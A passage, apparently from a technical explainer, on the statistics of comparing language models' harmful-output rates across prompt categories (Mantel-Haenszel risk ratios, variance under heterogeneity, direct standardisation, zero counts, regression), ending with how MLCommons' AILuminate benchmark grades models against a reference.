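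(36 × 200 / 400 + 88 × 800 / 1,600) / (80 × 200 / 400 + 32 × 800 / 1,600) = 62 / 56 = 1.11

The first model's ratio was 0.73, so the model that is safer in both categories appears much worse than the other. This happens because the first comparison used half privacy and half weapons prompts, while the second used one fifth privacy and four fifths weapons. The reference model does relatively well on weapons prompts, so any model compared with it mostly on those prompts looks worse.

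Epidemiologists have long known this problem in the standardised mortality ratio, which divides the deaths observed in a group by the number expected if the group had a standard population's death rates. According to Keiding and Clayton, Yule pointed out that the ratio of two legitimate indices need not itself be legitimate, and he judged the standardised mortality ratio to be "hardly a method of standardisation at all". Miettinen (1972) likewise objected in *Standardization of risk ratios* that ratios of observed to expected cases are not comparable between groups.

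As the reference sample sizes n0k grow, h_k approaches n1k, and the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio approaches this index, Σ a_k / Σ n1k p0k, which is the number of harmful outputs observed from the model under test divided by the number expected at the reference's rates. In the example, that limit is 184 / 328, or 0.56. A developer who compares each new release with one large archive of reference outputs is therefore computing something close to a standardised mortality ratio, on a mix that changes from release to release.

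The ratios are comparable if all the models under test have the same number of responses as each other in each category, because the weights h_k are then the same in every comparison. They are also comparable if each model's true ratio to the reference is the same in every category, because the weights then don't affect it.

### Greenland's objection and two replies

Greenland raised the general problem in 1982, in *Interpretation and estimation of summary ratios under heterogeneity*. Of the summary odds ratios then in use, only Mantel and Haenszel's and Miettinen's did not assume a common ratio. When the stratum ratios differ, Miettinen's estimators converge to meaningful epidemiological quantities, but the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio converges to a value that varies with "irrelevant features of the sampling design". Greenland proposed extending Miettinen's estimators to sparse data and using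 Mantel-Haenszel summaries only when a common ratio is a reasonable assumption.

His objection concerns the odds ratio and applies only partly to the risk ratio. The numerator of the pooled odds ratio is Σ h_k p1k (1 − p0k), so every term multiplies one model's harmful-output rate by the other's rate of non-harmful outputs. As Keiding and Clayton explain, neither that sum nor the denominator is the average of a meaningful quantity, so the pooled odds ratio can only be read as an average of ratios, and only when those ratios are roughly equal. In the pooled risk ratio, the numerator and denominator are each one model's harmful-output rate on a definite mix of prompts. Anyone who knows the sample sizes can work out that 0.73 compares the models on equal numbers of privacy and weapons prompts. The objection still applies in that nobody chose this mix, and another evaluation of the same models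 will probably use a different one.

In *A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators*, Noma and Nagashima partly defend the pooled risk ratio. They prove that it converges to Σ h_k p1k / Σ h_k p0k, with the true rates in place of the observed ones, and concede that the mix defined by h_k has no intrinsic epidemiological interest. But if q_k (1 − q_k) is the same in every category, h_k is proportional to N_k, and the pooled ratio is the more familiar ratio of the two models' rates standardised to the combined sample.

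They illustrate this with a study of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, and recurrence of the disease. The risk ratio was 0.91 in patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes and 0.67 in the others. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio was 0.830 and the ratio standardised to the combined sample was 0.832. In simulations modelled on the study, with 25,000 datasets for each scenario, these two pooled ratios stayed nearly identical even when one stratum's risk ratio was about twice the other's. They call this "somewhat unexpected", but it follows from the sample sizes. Tamoxifen users made up 62% of one stratum and 46% of the other, so q_k (1 − q_k) was almost constant, at 0.237 and 0.248. The product changes little when the split is close to even. It is 0.25 for an equal split and still 0.21 when one group supplies 70% of the responses.

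In their second example, on deaths among users of the drug clozapine, the products were 0.161 and 0.215. The two methods' estimates diverged slightly as heterogeneity increased, with means of 0.574 and 0.557 in one scenario. An evaluation of language models can easily be more unbalanced than either study. Suppose each model has 500 privacy responses, but on weapons the model under test has 950 and an older reference model has only 50. Weapons responses make up half the combined sample, but h_k is 250 for privacy and 47.5 for weapons. With the same rates as before, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 0.55 and the ratio standardised to the combined sample is 0.73. Noma and Nagashima advise against the Mantel-Haenszel method when heterogeneity is strong.

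The approximation may not help even where it is exact. The original example satisfies the condition, since q_k is 0.8 in one category and 0.2 in the other, so the product is 0.16 in both. In a medical cohort, the combined sample is at least a group of real patients, but here it consists of equal numbers of privacy and weapons responses only because the evaluators happened to collect them that way.

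The strongest defence of pooling when effects differ comes from work on randomised trials. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, prove that the pooled risk difference, Σ h_k (p1k − p0k) / Σ h_k, estimates the average treatment effect in a randomised trial. This effect is the difference between the rates that the whole trial population would have under each treatment. The result holds even if the difference varies between strata, although with many small strata it must not vary too much.

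Randomisation produces this result through the weights. If each prompt is randomly assigned to the model under test with the same probability π in every category, the expected value of h_k is π (1 − π)(N_k − 1), which is almost proportional to N_k when categories are large. The shared mix is then the mix of the prompts. Qiu and colleagues don't cover the risk ratio, but their argument also applies to it when categories are large. Each sum in the risk ratio becomes proportional to one model's overall rate on the prompts, so the pooled ratio estimates the ratio of those overall rates, whatever the category ratios are. The argument applies less well with many tiny categories, because a category with two responses gets on average half the weight that its size would justify, and one with a single response gets none.

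This result is of limited help where the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is most needed. If prompts are randomly assigned to the models, the category mixes are the same apart from chance and the crude ratio is already a fair comparison, so stratifying mainly improves precision. Qiu and colleagues explicitly distinguish using the estimator in trials from using it in observational studies. When developers test two models on separately assembled sets of prompts, the prompts are not randomly assigned, and the result gives no reason to think that h_k reflects any population of prompts.

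### The variance without a common ratio

The Greenland-Robins variance relies on the common ratio at one step, where it replaces p1k by R p0k in the variance of a category's error. The delta method, which approximates the variance of a function from its slope, avoids this substitution. For two models with independent responses, it gives the variance of ln R_MH as

Σ[h_k² p1k (1 − p1k) / n1k] / (Σ h_k p1k)² + Σ[h_k² p0k (1 − p0k) / n0k] / (Σ h_k p0k)²

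In the example, the two parts are 18.64 / 51.2² = 0.0071 and 31.95 / 70.4² = 0.0064, which sum to 0.0136 before rounding. The Greenland-Robins formula gives (25.600 + 8.192) / (51.2 × 70.4) = 0.0094, which is about 30% too small. Its 95% interval is 0.60 to 0.88, compared with 0.58 to 0.91 from the delta method. The narrower interval would contain the true value in only about 90% of repetitions.

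The source of the error is visible in a single category. There, the variance of the error exceeds the figure that Greenland and Robins's substitution implies by

h_k² (p1k − R p0k) × [(1 − p1k) / n1k − R (1 − p0k) / n0k]

If the risk ratio is the same in every category, the first bracket is always zero and the two formulas agree. In the example, it is negative for privacy, where the model under test does better than the pooled ratio implies, and positive for weapons, where it does worse. The second bracket has the same signs because the model under test has many privacy responses and few weapons responses. Both products are therefore positive, and the formula understates the variance. In general, the risk of understatement is greatest when the model under test has few responses in the categories where it does relatively badly.

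If both models have the same number of responses in each category, the differences add up to −½ Σ h_k (p1k − R p0k)², which is never positive. The Greenland-Robins interval is then slightly too wide. In the design with 100 privacy and 900 weapons prompts per model, the Greenland-Robins variance is 0.0184, while the delta method gives 0.0169.

These figures contradict Noma and Nagashima, who state that the Greenland-Robins variance for the risk ratio remains consistent when there is no common ratio. Ten times as many responses in the original example would divide both variances by ten, so one would still be 30% below the other. Their theorem correctly gives the delta-method variance, but they mistakenly assume that the usual estimator converges to it. Their simulations could not have revealed this mistake because they tested variances only for the odds ratio. Those variances were accurate.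 With true odds ratios of 1 and 2 in two large strata, the Robins-Breslow-Greenland formula gave an average standard error of 0.148, compared with an actual value of 0.147.

Qiu and colleagues found the same kind of error in the paper's claim about the risk difference. The usual variance for the risk difference, which Sato, Greenland and Robins published in 1989, also substitutes a common effect. In one of Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the true differences in three large strata were −50, −30 and +20 percentage points. Intervals based on Sato's variance contained the true value 97.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the test had 47% power, compared with 55% for a variance that does not assume a common difference. In other settings, Sato's variance was slightly too small. The standard errors also differed in a real trial of two chemotherapies with 156 patients at 21 institutions. The estimated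 difference was 5.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.0 by Sato's method and 7.3 by Qiu and colleagues' method.

Small categories need a further correction because p1k (1 − p1k) / n1k tends to be too small when n1k is small. Qiu and colleagues divide by n1k − 1 instead, which removes the bias if each language model has at least two responses in the category. The same change works in the formula for the risk ratio. Tan (2019), in *Analysis of odds, probability, and hazard ratios*, derives two variances for a closely related estimator of a probability ratio. The first relies on the assumed statistical model, and the second remains valid if that model is wrong. Evaluators who expect the category ratios to differ should use a variance of the second kind.

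### Standardising to a declared mix

If the trouble is that the sample sizes choose the mix, the evaluators can choose it themselves. This is direct standardisation, which is much older than the Mantel-Haenszel method. Keiding and Clayton credit it to the actuary F. G. P. Neison, who apparently worked it out over Christmas 1843. He was answering a proposal to compare districts by the average age at which people died, which is misleading when the districts have different age structures. Let s_k be the declared share of category k, with the shares adding up to 1. The standardised risk ratio is

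R_S = Σ s_k p1k / Σ s_k p0k

and the variance of its logarithm is

Σ[s_k² p1k (1 − p1k) / n1k] / (Σ s_k p1k)² + Σ[s_k² p0k (1 − p0k) / n0k] / (Σ s_k p0k)²

These are the delta-method formulas above with s_k in place of h_k. *The STDRATE Procedure*, a page in the manual for the statistics package SAS, gives the same calculation and notes that rates standardised to one reference population provide valid comparisons between several groups. Standardisation correctly orders the two models that the Mantel-Haenszel ratios ranked wrongly. On a mix of half privacy and half weapons, the first has a ratio of 0.73 and the second 0.66. Dividing the second ratio by the first cancels the reference model's rate and compares the two models directly, with 14.5% for the second against 16% for the first.

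An evaluator has at least three plausible ways to choose the shares. Equal weights need no outside information. Weights from deployment traffic, in the spirit of *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reflect how often users ask about each subject. Severity weights multiply the traffic shares by how bad a harmful output in each category would be. The table applies all three to the original sample sizes, using invented traffic of 90% privacy and 10% weapons. It counts a harmful weapons output as 81 times as bad as a harmful privacy output, so the severity-weighted shares are 10% privacy and 90% weapons.

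| Declared mix (privacy / weapons) | Model under test | Reference model | Risk ratio | Variance of log | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (50 / 50) | 16.0% | 22.0% | 0.73 | 0.0136 | 0.58–0.91 |
| Traffic (90 / 10) | 19.2% | 36.4% | 0.53 | 0.0119 | 0.43–0.65 |
| Traffic × severity (10 / 90) | 12.8% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.0350 | 1.17–2.43 |

The answers differ as much as before, but each now corresponds to a question that the evaluators have stated. People can also argue about how much worse one kind of harm is than another. With this traffic, the model under test is the safer choice unless a harmful weapons output is more than 22.5 times as bad as a harmful privacy output. The traffic weights correct only the proportions of the categories. If the prompts within a category are more adversarial than those users send, the standardised rates will still be higher than the rates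 in deployment.

Standardising to a chosen mix makes the estimate less precise. The loss is clearest in the first version of the example, where both category ratios were 0.50 and every method estimates the same quantity. The Mantel-Haenszel variance there was 0.0126, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.62. Standardising to 10% privacy and 90% weapons raises the variance to 0.065 and widens the interval to 0.30 to 0.82, because most of the weight falls on a category in which the model under test produced only four harmful outputs. An evaluator would need about five times as many responses to recover the lost precision. Choosing the mix before testing allows the evaluator to avoid much of this loss by collecting more responses in the heavily weighted categories. In the version with ratios of 0.5 and 3, using weapons prompts for 900 of each model's 1,000 prompts roughly halves the variance for the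 10/90 mix, from 0.0350 to 0.0169.

Direct standardisation also needs a rate from both models in every category that has a positive share. In *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a chapter for the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day compared death rates among Montana smelter workers over several decades. They had to restrict the calculation to ages 40 to 79 because the other age groups had no data in at least one period. A declared mix makes such gaps impossible to overlook, whereas a Mantel-Haenszel ratio drops the affected categories automatically and so changes the mix without warning.

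An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results can pick them to get a preferred answer, which in the example could be any ratio between 0.5 and 3. Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher noticed in 1915 that different standard populations lead to different answers and that someone would usually object to any one of them. According to Keiding and Clayton, Pearson and Tocher therefore tested for a difference using whichever weights made it largest, which were sometimes negative. Breslow and Day recommend a published set of weights over one that the investigator constructs for the occasion. They also warn that some rankings depend on the standard population chosen. Stomach cancer rates kept rising with age in Iceland but appeared to decline among the oldest people in Miyagi, Japan, so the ranking of the two places depends on how many old people the standard population contains.

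### Tests of homogeneity

Whether any of this matters for a particular pair of models depends on how much their category ratios differ. The usual test of homogeneity asks whether the observed ratios vary by more than random error would produce. With L_k for the logarithm of the risk ratio in category k, V_k for its variance and L for the average of the L_k with weights 1/V_k, the statistic is

Q = Σ (L_k − L)² / V_k

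If the true ratio is the same in all K categories and each has a reasonable number of harmful outputs, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For two categories with ratios of 0.5 and 3, the values of V_k are 0.0125 and 0.0667, so Q is 40.6, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

The test can miss differences between categories that are large enough to matter. Suppose that the model under test halves the rate on privacy prompts but does not change the rate on weapons prompts, where it produces 8 harmful outputs in 200 responses and the reference produces 32 in 800. Q is then 2.96, which is not significant. If these were the true rates, an evaluation of this size, with 2,000 responses in all, would detect the heterogeneity only about 40% of the time. The pooled ratio would be 0.55, and a reader who took the test result as evidence of a common ratio would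 wrongly conclude that the model under test nearly halves harmful output on weapons prompts too. The test also fails when one of the models has no harmful outputs in a category.

With a large amount of data, the test has the opposite problem. According to slides from a Cochrane workshop on heterogeneity, the test often misses real heterogeneity but has excessive power to detect unimportant differences when there are many studies, and it is not useful if some heterogeneity is inevitable. Some is surely inevitable between kinds of harm as different as privacy and weapons. Higgins and Thompson (2002), in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*, proposed measuring the extent of heterogeneity instead. The best-known measure of this kind, I², is (Q − K + 1) / Q, the proportion of the variability between estimates that is due to heterogeneity rather than random error. For the ratios of 0.5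 and 1, I² is 66%. With ten times as many responses and the same ratios it would be 97%, so it does not show how far apart the ratios are.

Heterogeneity also depends on the measure. In the tamoxifen study, the risk ratios were rather different, at 0.91 and 0.67, but the risk differences were similar, at −3.0 and −3.5 percentage points. When the reference rates differ across categories, the ratio and the difference cannot both be constant unless the groups being compared do not differ at all. Evidence against a common risk ratio therefore does not prove that two models differ irregularly, and another measure may summarise the difference better.

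Since neither the test nor I² can establish that a single figure is adequate, the category ratios should be reported with the pooled one. In the example, they are 0.50 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.62) for privacy and 3.00 (1.81 to 4.98) for weapons. With a table of the rates, the numbers of responses and these intervals, a reader can recompute the comparison for any mix of categories and see which categories have too few responses to support a conclusion. The statistician S. J. Kilpatrick argued similarly in 1962 for testing heterogeneity before using any mortality index. In a passage that Keiding and Clayton quote, he wrote that without the detail, conclusions from the index "may apply to none of the individuals studied".

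## Simulation studies of small samples and rare harmful outputs

The formulas for the pooled ratio and its interval are approximations that become accurate as data accumulate. Statisticians use simulations to find out how much data is enough. They choose the true rates, generate thousands of artificial datasets from them, and apply each method to every dataset. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 95%. Power is the share of datasets in which a method detects a real difference.

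The simulations discussed here come from medicine, where patients take the place of responses. Prompt categories correspond to strata in simulations of a single trial, and to whole studies in simulations of meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The same arithmetic applies, but meta-analysts often treat their studies as a random sample of all the studies researchers might have run, while evaluators usually want an answer about the specific categories they tested.

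### Frequent events

*A Modified Poisson Regression Approach to Prospective Studies with Binary Data* (Zou, 2004) reports a simulation that resembles an evaluation with unequal category mixes. The simulation has two strata, and the first contains 60% of the exposed group and 40% of the unexposed group. Event rates range from 20% to 90%, the true risk ratio is 1, 2 or 3, and the total sample is 100, 200 or 500 people. With 1,000 datasets for each combination, coverage of the Mantel-Haenszel intervals ranged from 94.7% to 96.9%. Zou notes but does not explain the disagreement with an earlier study by McNutt and colleagues, which found coverage below 95%.

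The estimated ratios were too high by an average of 4% to 11% with 100 people and by less than 2% with 500. The bias arises because a chance shortage of events in the denominator raises a ratio more than an equally large surplus lowers it. The relative bias is roughly one divided by the expected number of events in the comparison group. Zou's worst case had 11 expected events and a bias of 10.6%. By the same rule, a reference model expected to produce ten harmful outputs makes the model under test look about 10% worse than it is, on average, and one expected to produce a hundred makes it look about 1% worse.

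Vanderbeek and colleagues simulated randomised trials with 800 patients in five strata and control-group event rates of 30% to 50%. They ran 1,000 trials for each of 18 settings and compared the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio, using the Greenland-Robins variance, with the crude ratio. When the treatment had no effect, the stratified analysis gave a false positive in 4.2% to 5.8% of trials, close to the intended 5%. When the true ratio was 0.75, the stratified analysis had 90% power in the main scenario, compared with 82% for the crude ratio. Its power was higher because the strata predicted the outcome fairly well, which reduced the variance by about 20%.

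In one setting with a stated true ratio of 0.75, coverage fell to 85.4%. The Mantel-Haenszel method probably did not cause this, because the crude ratio had almost the same coverage, at 86.0%. The crude ratio's mean squared error was 0.0094, but random error alone should have produced only about 0.0054. The difference corresponds to a systematic error of about 0.06 in the ratio, which is enough to explain the low coverage. A crude ratio from a randomised trial of this size has hardly any bias, so the most likely explanation is that the simulated population's true ratio was not exactly 0.75.

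### Rare events and few categories

*Confidence interval estimation for the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk ratio* (2021) gives a simple formula for Poisson counts, the usual approximation for rare events. If both groups have equal numbers in every stratum, the variance of the log ratio is

1 / Σ a_k + 1 / Σ c_k

The formula doesn't include the number of strata or the number of responses. If the model under test has 12 harmful outputs and the reference has 24, the ratio is 0.50 and its interval runs from 0.25 to 1.00. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the harmful-output rate, evaluators would need enough responses to expect about 25 harmful outputs from the model under test and 49 from the reference. That takes 4,900 responses from each model if the reference's rate is 1%, and 49,000 from each if it is 0.1%.

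*Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events* (Hodkinson and Kontopantelis, 2021) compared nine ways of pooling odds ratios, which nearly equal risk ratios at low rates. It simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 360 scenarios, which varied the number of studies (3 to 20), the total number of patients (1,500 to 50,000), the event rate (1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000) and the share of patients in the treatment group (half or a tenth). When the true odds ratio was the same in every study, the methods differed little in coverage and power, and bias was low at the 1-in-1,000 rate. At the lowest rate, the ordinary Mantel-Haenszel method was the best or among the best in all balanced designs with at least 3,500 patients and five studies. The methods performed worse with uneven groups, and at the lowest rate, power stayed below 20% in most settings where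 the treatment group held a tenth of the patients.

Performance fell sharply when the studies' true odds ratios differed. At the lowest event rate, no method's average of coverage and power exceeded 50% once heterogeneity passed an I² of 20%. Hodkinson and Kontopantelis call 20% small, but at that level most of the studies' odds ratios range from a sixth of the typical value to six times it. At 50%, the factor is about 35 instead of six. Few pairs of language models are likely to have odds ratios that vary this much from one category to the next.

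The results for very rare events also don't fit the stated design. With 1,500 patients and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the average number of events is 0.15, so about 86% of datasets without heterogeneity should contain no events and give no odds ratio. But Hodkinson and Kontopantelis report that every method converged in every scenario. Either the simulated rates were higher than stated or the software handled empty datasets in a way the paper doesn't describe. Their ranking of methods for the rarest events therefore deserves little weight.

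Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, simulated meta-analyses of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 studies. They drew the study sizes and event rates from distributions fitted to real medical reviews, with a median of 102 patients per study and a median event rate of 13% in the control group. For each number of studies, they generated 10,000 datasets with no average effect and 10,000 with an average effect. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio had coverage of at most 82%. With two studies and no average effect, it gave no usable result in about 6% of datasets. Felsch and colleagues did not test the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio because the odds ratio had performed poorly.

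The best-performing method was a beta-binomial model, which treats the event rates in each group as draws from a beta distribution. Its coverage for the odds ratio was at or close to 95%, and it needs no correction for zero counts. However, it does not account for which treatment group belongs with which control group. In an evaluation of language models, that would weaken the comparison within categories, which is the reason for stratifying. The beta-binomial model also failed to converge in about 18% of datasets when estimating the risk ratio.

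Much of the shortfall in the Mantel-Haenszel method's 82% coverage comes from how the simulation defined a correct interval. Felsch and colleagues drew each study's log odds ratio from a normal distribution and counted an interval as correct if it contained the mean of that distribution. An interval for that mean has to account for random variation in which studies were drawn, and the Mantel-Haenszel interval does not. Evaluators with a fixed list of categories don't face this source of error. When Felsch and colleagues kept only the datasets without statistically significant heterogeneity, coverage with four studies and no average effect rose to 89%.

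Averaging logarithms also sets a different target. Suppose two equally large categories have the same reference rate and true ratios of 0.5 and 2. The average of the logarithms gives a ratio of 1, but the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio converges to 1.25, the correct ratio of the two models' rates on an equal mix. A simulation that took 1 as the truth would count accurate intervals around 1.25 as failures. *Confidence interval estimation for the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk ratio* identifies the same mismatch and reports that a bootstrap, described below, has reasonable coverage when the target is the quantity being estimated.

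### Very small samples

*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* concerns risk differences, not ratios, so it is only indirectly relevant to the pooled risk ratio. The study simulated trials with 30, 60, 90, 120 or 150 patients in four strata, defined by two yes-or-no characteristics. The control rate was 20%, and the true difference was 0, 15 or 30 percentage points. The study tested ten methods in 45 scenarios, with 50,000 simulated trials in each scenario.

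The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference was almost unbiased, but its intervals were too narrow in the smallest trials. Tests based on it gave too many false positives in trials with fewer than about 120 patients. At that size, the control group has about 12 events, spread over four strata. Sato's variance and the newer variance from Qiu and colleagues behaved almost identically, so allowing for heterogeneity did not fix the problem. The Mantel-Haenszel test's false-positive rate stayed near 5% at every size. The test failed only when every patient had the same outcome, which happened in about 0.16% of datasets, all with 30 patients. Evaluators with a handful of harmful outputs can therefore trust the test more than the interval for the risk difference.

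Neither method can make up for a lack of data. With either method, the power to detect a difference of 15 points rose from about 10% with 30 patients to 60% with 150.

### The Greenland-Robins variance under heterogeneity

Vanderbeek and colleagues state that the Greenland-Robins variance is consistent even when the risk ratio differs between strata, a result they credit to Noma and Nagashima. The claim is doubtful, because the formula gave a variance about 30% too small in the example with ratios of 0.5 and 3. Greenland and Robins did not make this claim, and *Confidence interval estimation for the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk ratio* quotes their warning that the formulas were "derived under the assumption of homogeneity across strata of the effect parameter".

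The simulations provide little support for the claim. Noma and Nagashima tested variances only for the odds ratio. Vanderbeek and colleagues set one ratio for the whole trial population and did not compare cases where the ratio was the same in every stratum with cases where it varied. Their good results when the treatment has no effect do not test the claim either, because the ratio is then 1 in every stratum.

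If both models have equal numbers of responses in each category, the simple variance for rare events, 1/Σ a_k + 1/Σ c_k, holds even if the risk ratio differs between categories. Evaluators can therefore safely use the Greenland-Robins interval when these numbers are equal and harmful outputs are rare.

When the ratios differ, *Confidence interval estimation for the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk ratio* recommends a bootstrap that resamples whole studies. A bootstrap draws many new datasets from the observed one and measures how much the estimate varies. For evaluators, the equivalent would be to resample whole harm categories. That would treat categories such as privacy and weapons as a random sample from a larger population of harms, which makes little sense when the list is fixed. Evaluators would do better to resample prompts within each category or use the delta-method variance.

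### Zero counts and missing categories

In an evaluation with many categories, a model will often produce no harmful output in some of them. The table adds one category at a time to the original two-category example, in which both ratios are 0.50.

| Category added | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval | Pooled risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40–0.62 | −11.0 points |
| Neither model harmful in 500 responses each | 0.50 | 0.40–0.62 | −6.2 points |
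| Model under test harmful in 90 of 300, reference not tested | 0.50 | 0.40–0.62 | −11.0 points |
| Model under test harmful in 3 of 100, reference in 0 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.65 | −9.1 points |

If neither model produces a harmful output in a category, a_k, c_k and m_k are all zero, so the category adds nothing to the ratio or to its variance. This is reasonable because zero counts for both models are compatible with any ratio of true rates. Including the category does change the risk difference, since the models then perform identically on a large part of the evaluation. A model with no harmful outputs in 500 responses could still plausibly have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which may matter a great deal if the category is bioweapons.

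The category that only one model answered is more troubling. The model under test was harmful in 30% of its responses there, yet none of the pooled figures changed. Software can drop the category without an error message. This problem is especially likely when evaluators add a category after testing the reference model. Evaluators can guard against it by reporting how many categories the pooled ratio includes and what share of each model's responses those categories contain.

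The pooled ratio is undefined when the reference model gives no harmful responses in any shared category. Suppose the tested model gives 6 harmful responses in 1,000 and the reference model gives none in 1,000. Adding ½ to every cell gives a ratio of 13, with an interval from 0.73 to 230, while adding 0.1 gives a ratio of 61. The data provide no basis for choosing between these constants, so the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's choice.

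The risk difference is better to report here. It is 0.6 percentage points, with an approximate interval of 0.1 to 1.1 points, although intervals based on so few events tend to be too narrow. The data also support a lower limit for the risk ratio, R. If harm is rare and the models have equal numbers of responses, each harmful output comes from the model under test with probability R / (1 + R). If R were below about 1.2, all six harmful outputs would come from that model less than 2.5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore report a lower limit of about 1.2 for the ratio and no upper limit.

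Corrections can also distort the pooled ratio when it is already well defined. With equal numbers of responses from each model, they pull the ratio towards 1. For example, average counts of 2 and 1 become 2.5 and 1.5, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.67. With unequal numbers, they pull it towards a false difference. Suppose evaluators add 20 categories to the two-category example, each with 100 responses from the model under test and 1,000 archived responses from the reference, none of them harmful. Adding ½ to every cell gives the model under test an apparent rate of 0.5% in each new category and the reference 0.05%. The correction alone raises the pooled ratio from 0.50 to 0.62, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.76.

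The Mantel-Haenszel sums don't need a continuity correction, but some software applies one anyway. Hodkinson and Kontopantelis noted in 2021 that RevMan, Cochrane's program for reviews, offered the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio only with a correction. An analyst should check whether their software applies one before pooling sparse categories.

### Log-binomial and Poisson regression

Regression can estimate the same common ratio. The model is

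ln(harmful-output rate) = α_k + βx

where x is 1 for the model under test and 0 for the reference, and α_k sets the reference rate in category k. The common risk ratio is exp(β). Log-binomial regression fits this equation by maximum likelihood, treating each response as harmful or not. The fitting can fail because the equation allows rates above 100%, which a binomial outcome cannot have. In one of Zou's examples, a trial with 172 diabetic patients, the software found no solution until he had tried a variety of starting values.

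Poisson regression avoids the problem by treating the outcomes as counts with no upper limit, but this makes its usual variance too large. For a single category, the variance is 1/a_k + 1/c_k, without the subtracted terms 1/n1k and 1/n0k, which gives 0.0188 instead of 0.0125 for the privacy prompts. Zou's modified Poisson regression instead uses a robust variance, calculated from the differences between observed and fitted outcomes, which restores the missing terms exactly. In his simulations, coverage was 98% to 99% for ordinary Poisson regression, 94.4% to 96.5% for the modified version, and 93.4% to 95.8% for log-binomial regression. Neither modified Poisson nor log-binomial regression had a clear advantage over the Mantel-Haenszel method.

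The similarity has an algebraic reason. Using the likelihood in *Confidence interval estimation for the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk ratio*, one can show that Poisson regression with a separate α_k for each category finds the R that solves

Σ (a_k n0k − R c_k n1k) / (n0k + R n1k) = 0

Replacing the denominator with N_k gives the Mantel-Haenszel equation, so the two estimates are identical when both models have the same number of responses in each category, and usually close otherwise. Holling, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis*, pooled eight trials of self-help books for young people with depression or anxiety, two of which had no events in either group. The risk ratio for dropping out was 1.86 (1.26 to 2.74) by Mantel-Haenszel and 1.84 (1.22 to 2.77) by Poisson regression.

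Poisson regression also works with many tiny categories. In the earlier example, where each model responded once to each of 1,000 prompts, it gives the correct ratio of 0.50. Log-binomial regression with a separate term for each prompt is the maximum likelihood method that gave 0.38, so it offers its slight gain in precision only when categories are few and large.

The methods give different estimates when the risk ratio varies between categories. Zou reanalysed a trial of a blood substitute in 93 trauma patients, whose risk ratios for death were 1.54, 4.62 and 4.78 in three groups by severity of injury. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio was 2.28 and modified Poisson regression gave 2.30, but log-binomial regression gave 1.94, probably because maximum likelihood gives more weight to the most severely injured group, where high death rates made the estimated ratio most precise. Poisson regression also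 implicitly weights the categories, and in the example with ratios of 0.5 and 3 it gives 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the Mantel-Haenszel method. Its robust variance does not assume a common ratio, but Zou's simulations covered only cases where both strata had the same ratio.

Regression has an advantage when evaluators need to adjust for more than hazard category. Twelve hazards, ten languages and five styles of attack make 600 strata, and many would drop out because they contain responses from only one model. A regression can use 12 terms for hazard, 9 for language and 4 for attack style, and can include a continuous measure such as prompt length. But it assumes that these factors multiply the rate independently. If a style of attack works much better in some languages than in others, the adjustment will be incomplete. Analysts should avoid fitting a logistic regression and then converting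 its odds ratio into a risk ratio. In an example from Zou where the true ratio is 2.0 in both strata, that conversion gives 2.98, and more data would not correct the error.

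## Benchmarks in which every model answers the same prompts

Evaluators don't need to adjust for category mix when every model answers the same prompts. MLCommons runs two public benchmarks this way, and both report results as a risk ratio against a reference model. Sharing prompts still affects the confidence interval, because two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

### AILuminate's prompts and grades

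AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots in exchanges of one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 English prompts, which MLCommons drew at random from one pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Developers can practise on one set. MLCommons bases the official grades on the other, which it keeps confidential to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

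A system's score is its harmful-output rate, and S* is that score divided by the reference's score. S* limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 separate the grades Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. Only the top grade, Excellent, does not depend on the reference. It requires a harmful-output rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 harmful outputs in 12,000 responses. MLCommons grades each system overall and within each hazard. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

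Sources give different version numbers for AILuminate. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 official prompts per language for that version. In June 2026, MLCommons' scope page still described the safety test as v1.0. But Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, refer to a Safety Benchmark v1.4 and label responses by version 1.4 of the assessment standard. The grade limits are the same throughout, apart from a small inconsistency at the boundaries. A ratio of exactly 0.5 is Very Good in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, but the scope page limits that grade to ratios below 0.5.

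### Why the crude and pooled ratios agree

Suppose that n1k / n0k, the ratio of the two models' sample sizes, is the same number r in every category. Then n1k = r n0k and N_k = (1 + r) n0k, and the terms of the Mantel-Haenszel sums simplify to

a_k n0k / N_k = a_k / (1 + r)

c_k n1k / N_k = r c_k / (1 + r)

The factor 1 + r cancels when one sum is divided by the other. Since Σ n1k = r Σ n0k, the result is

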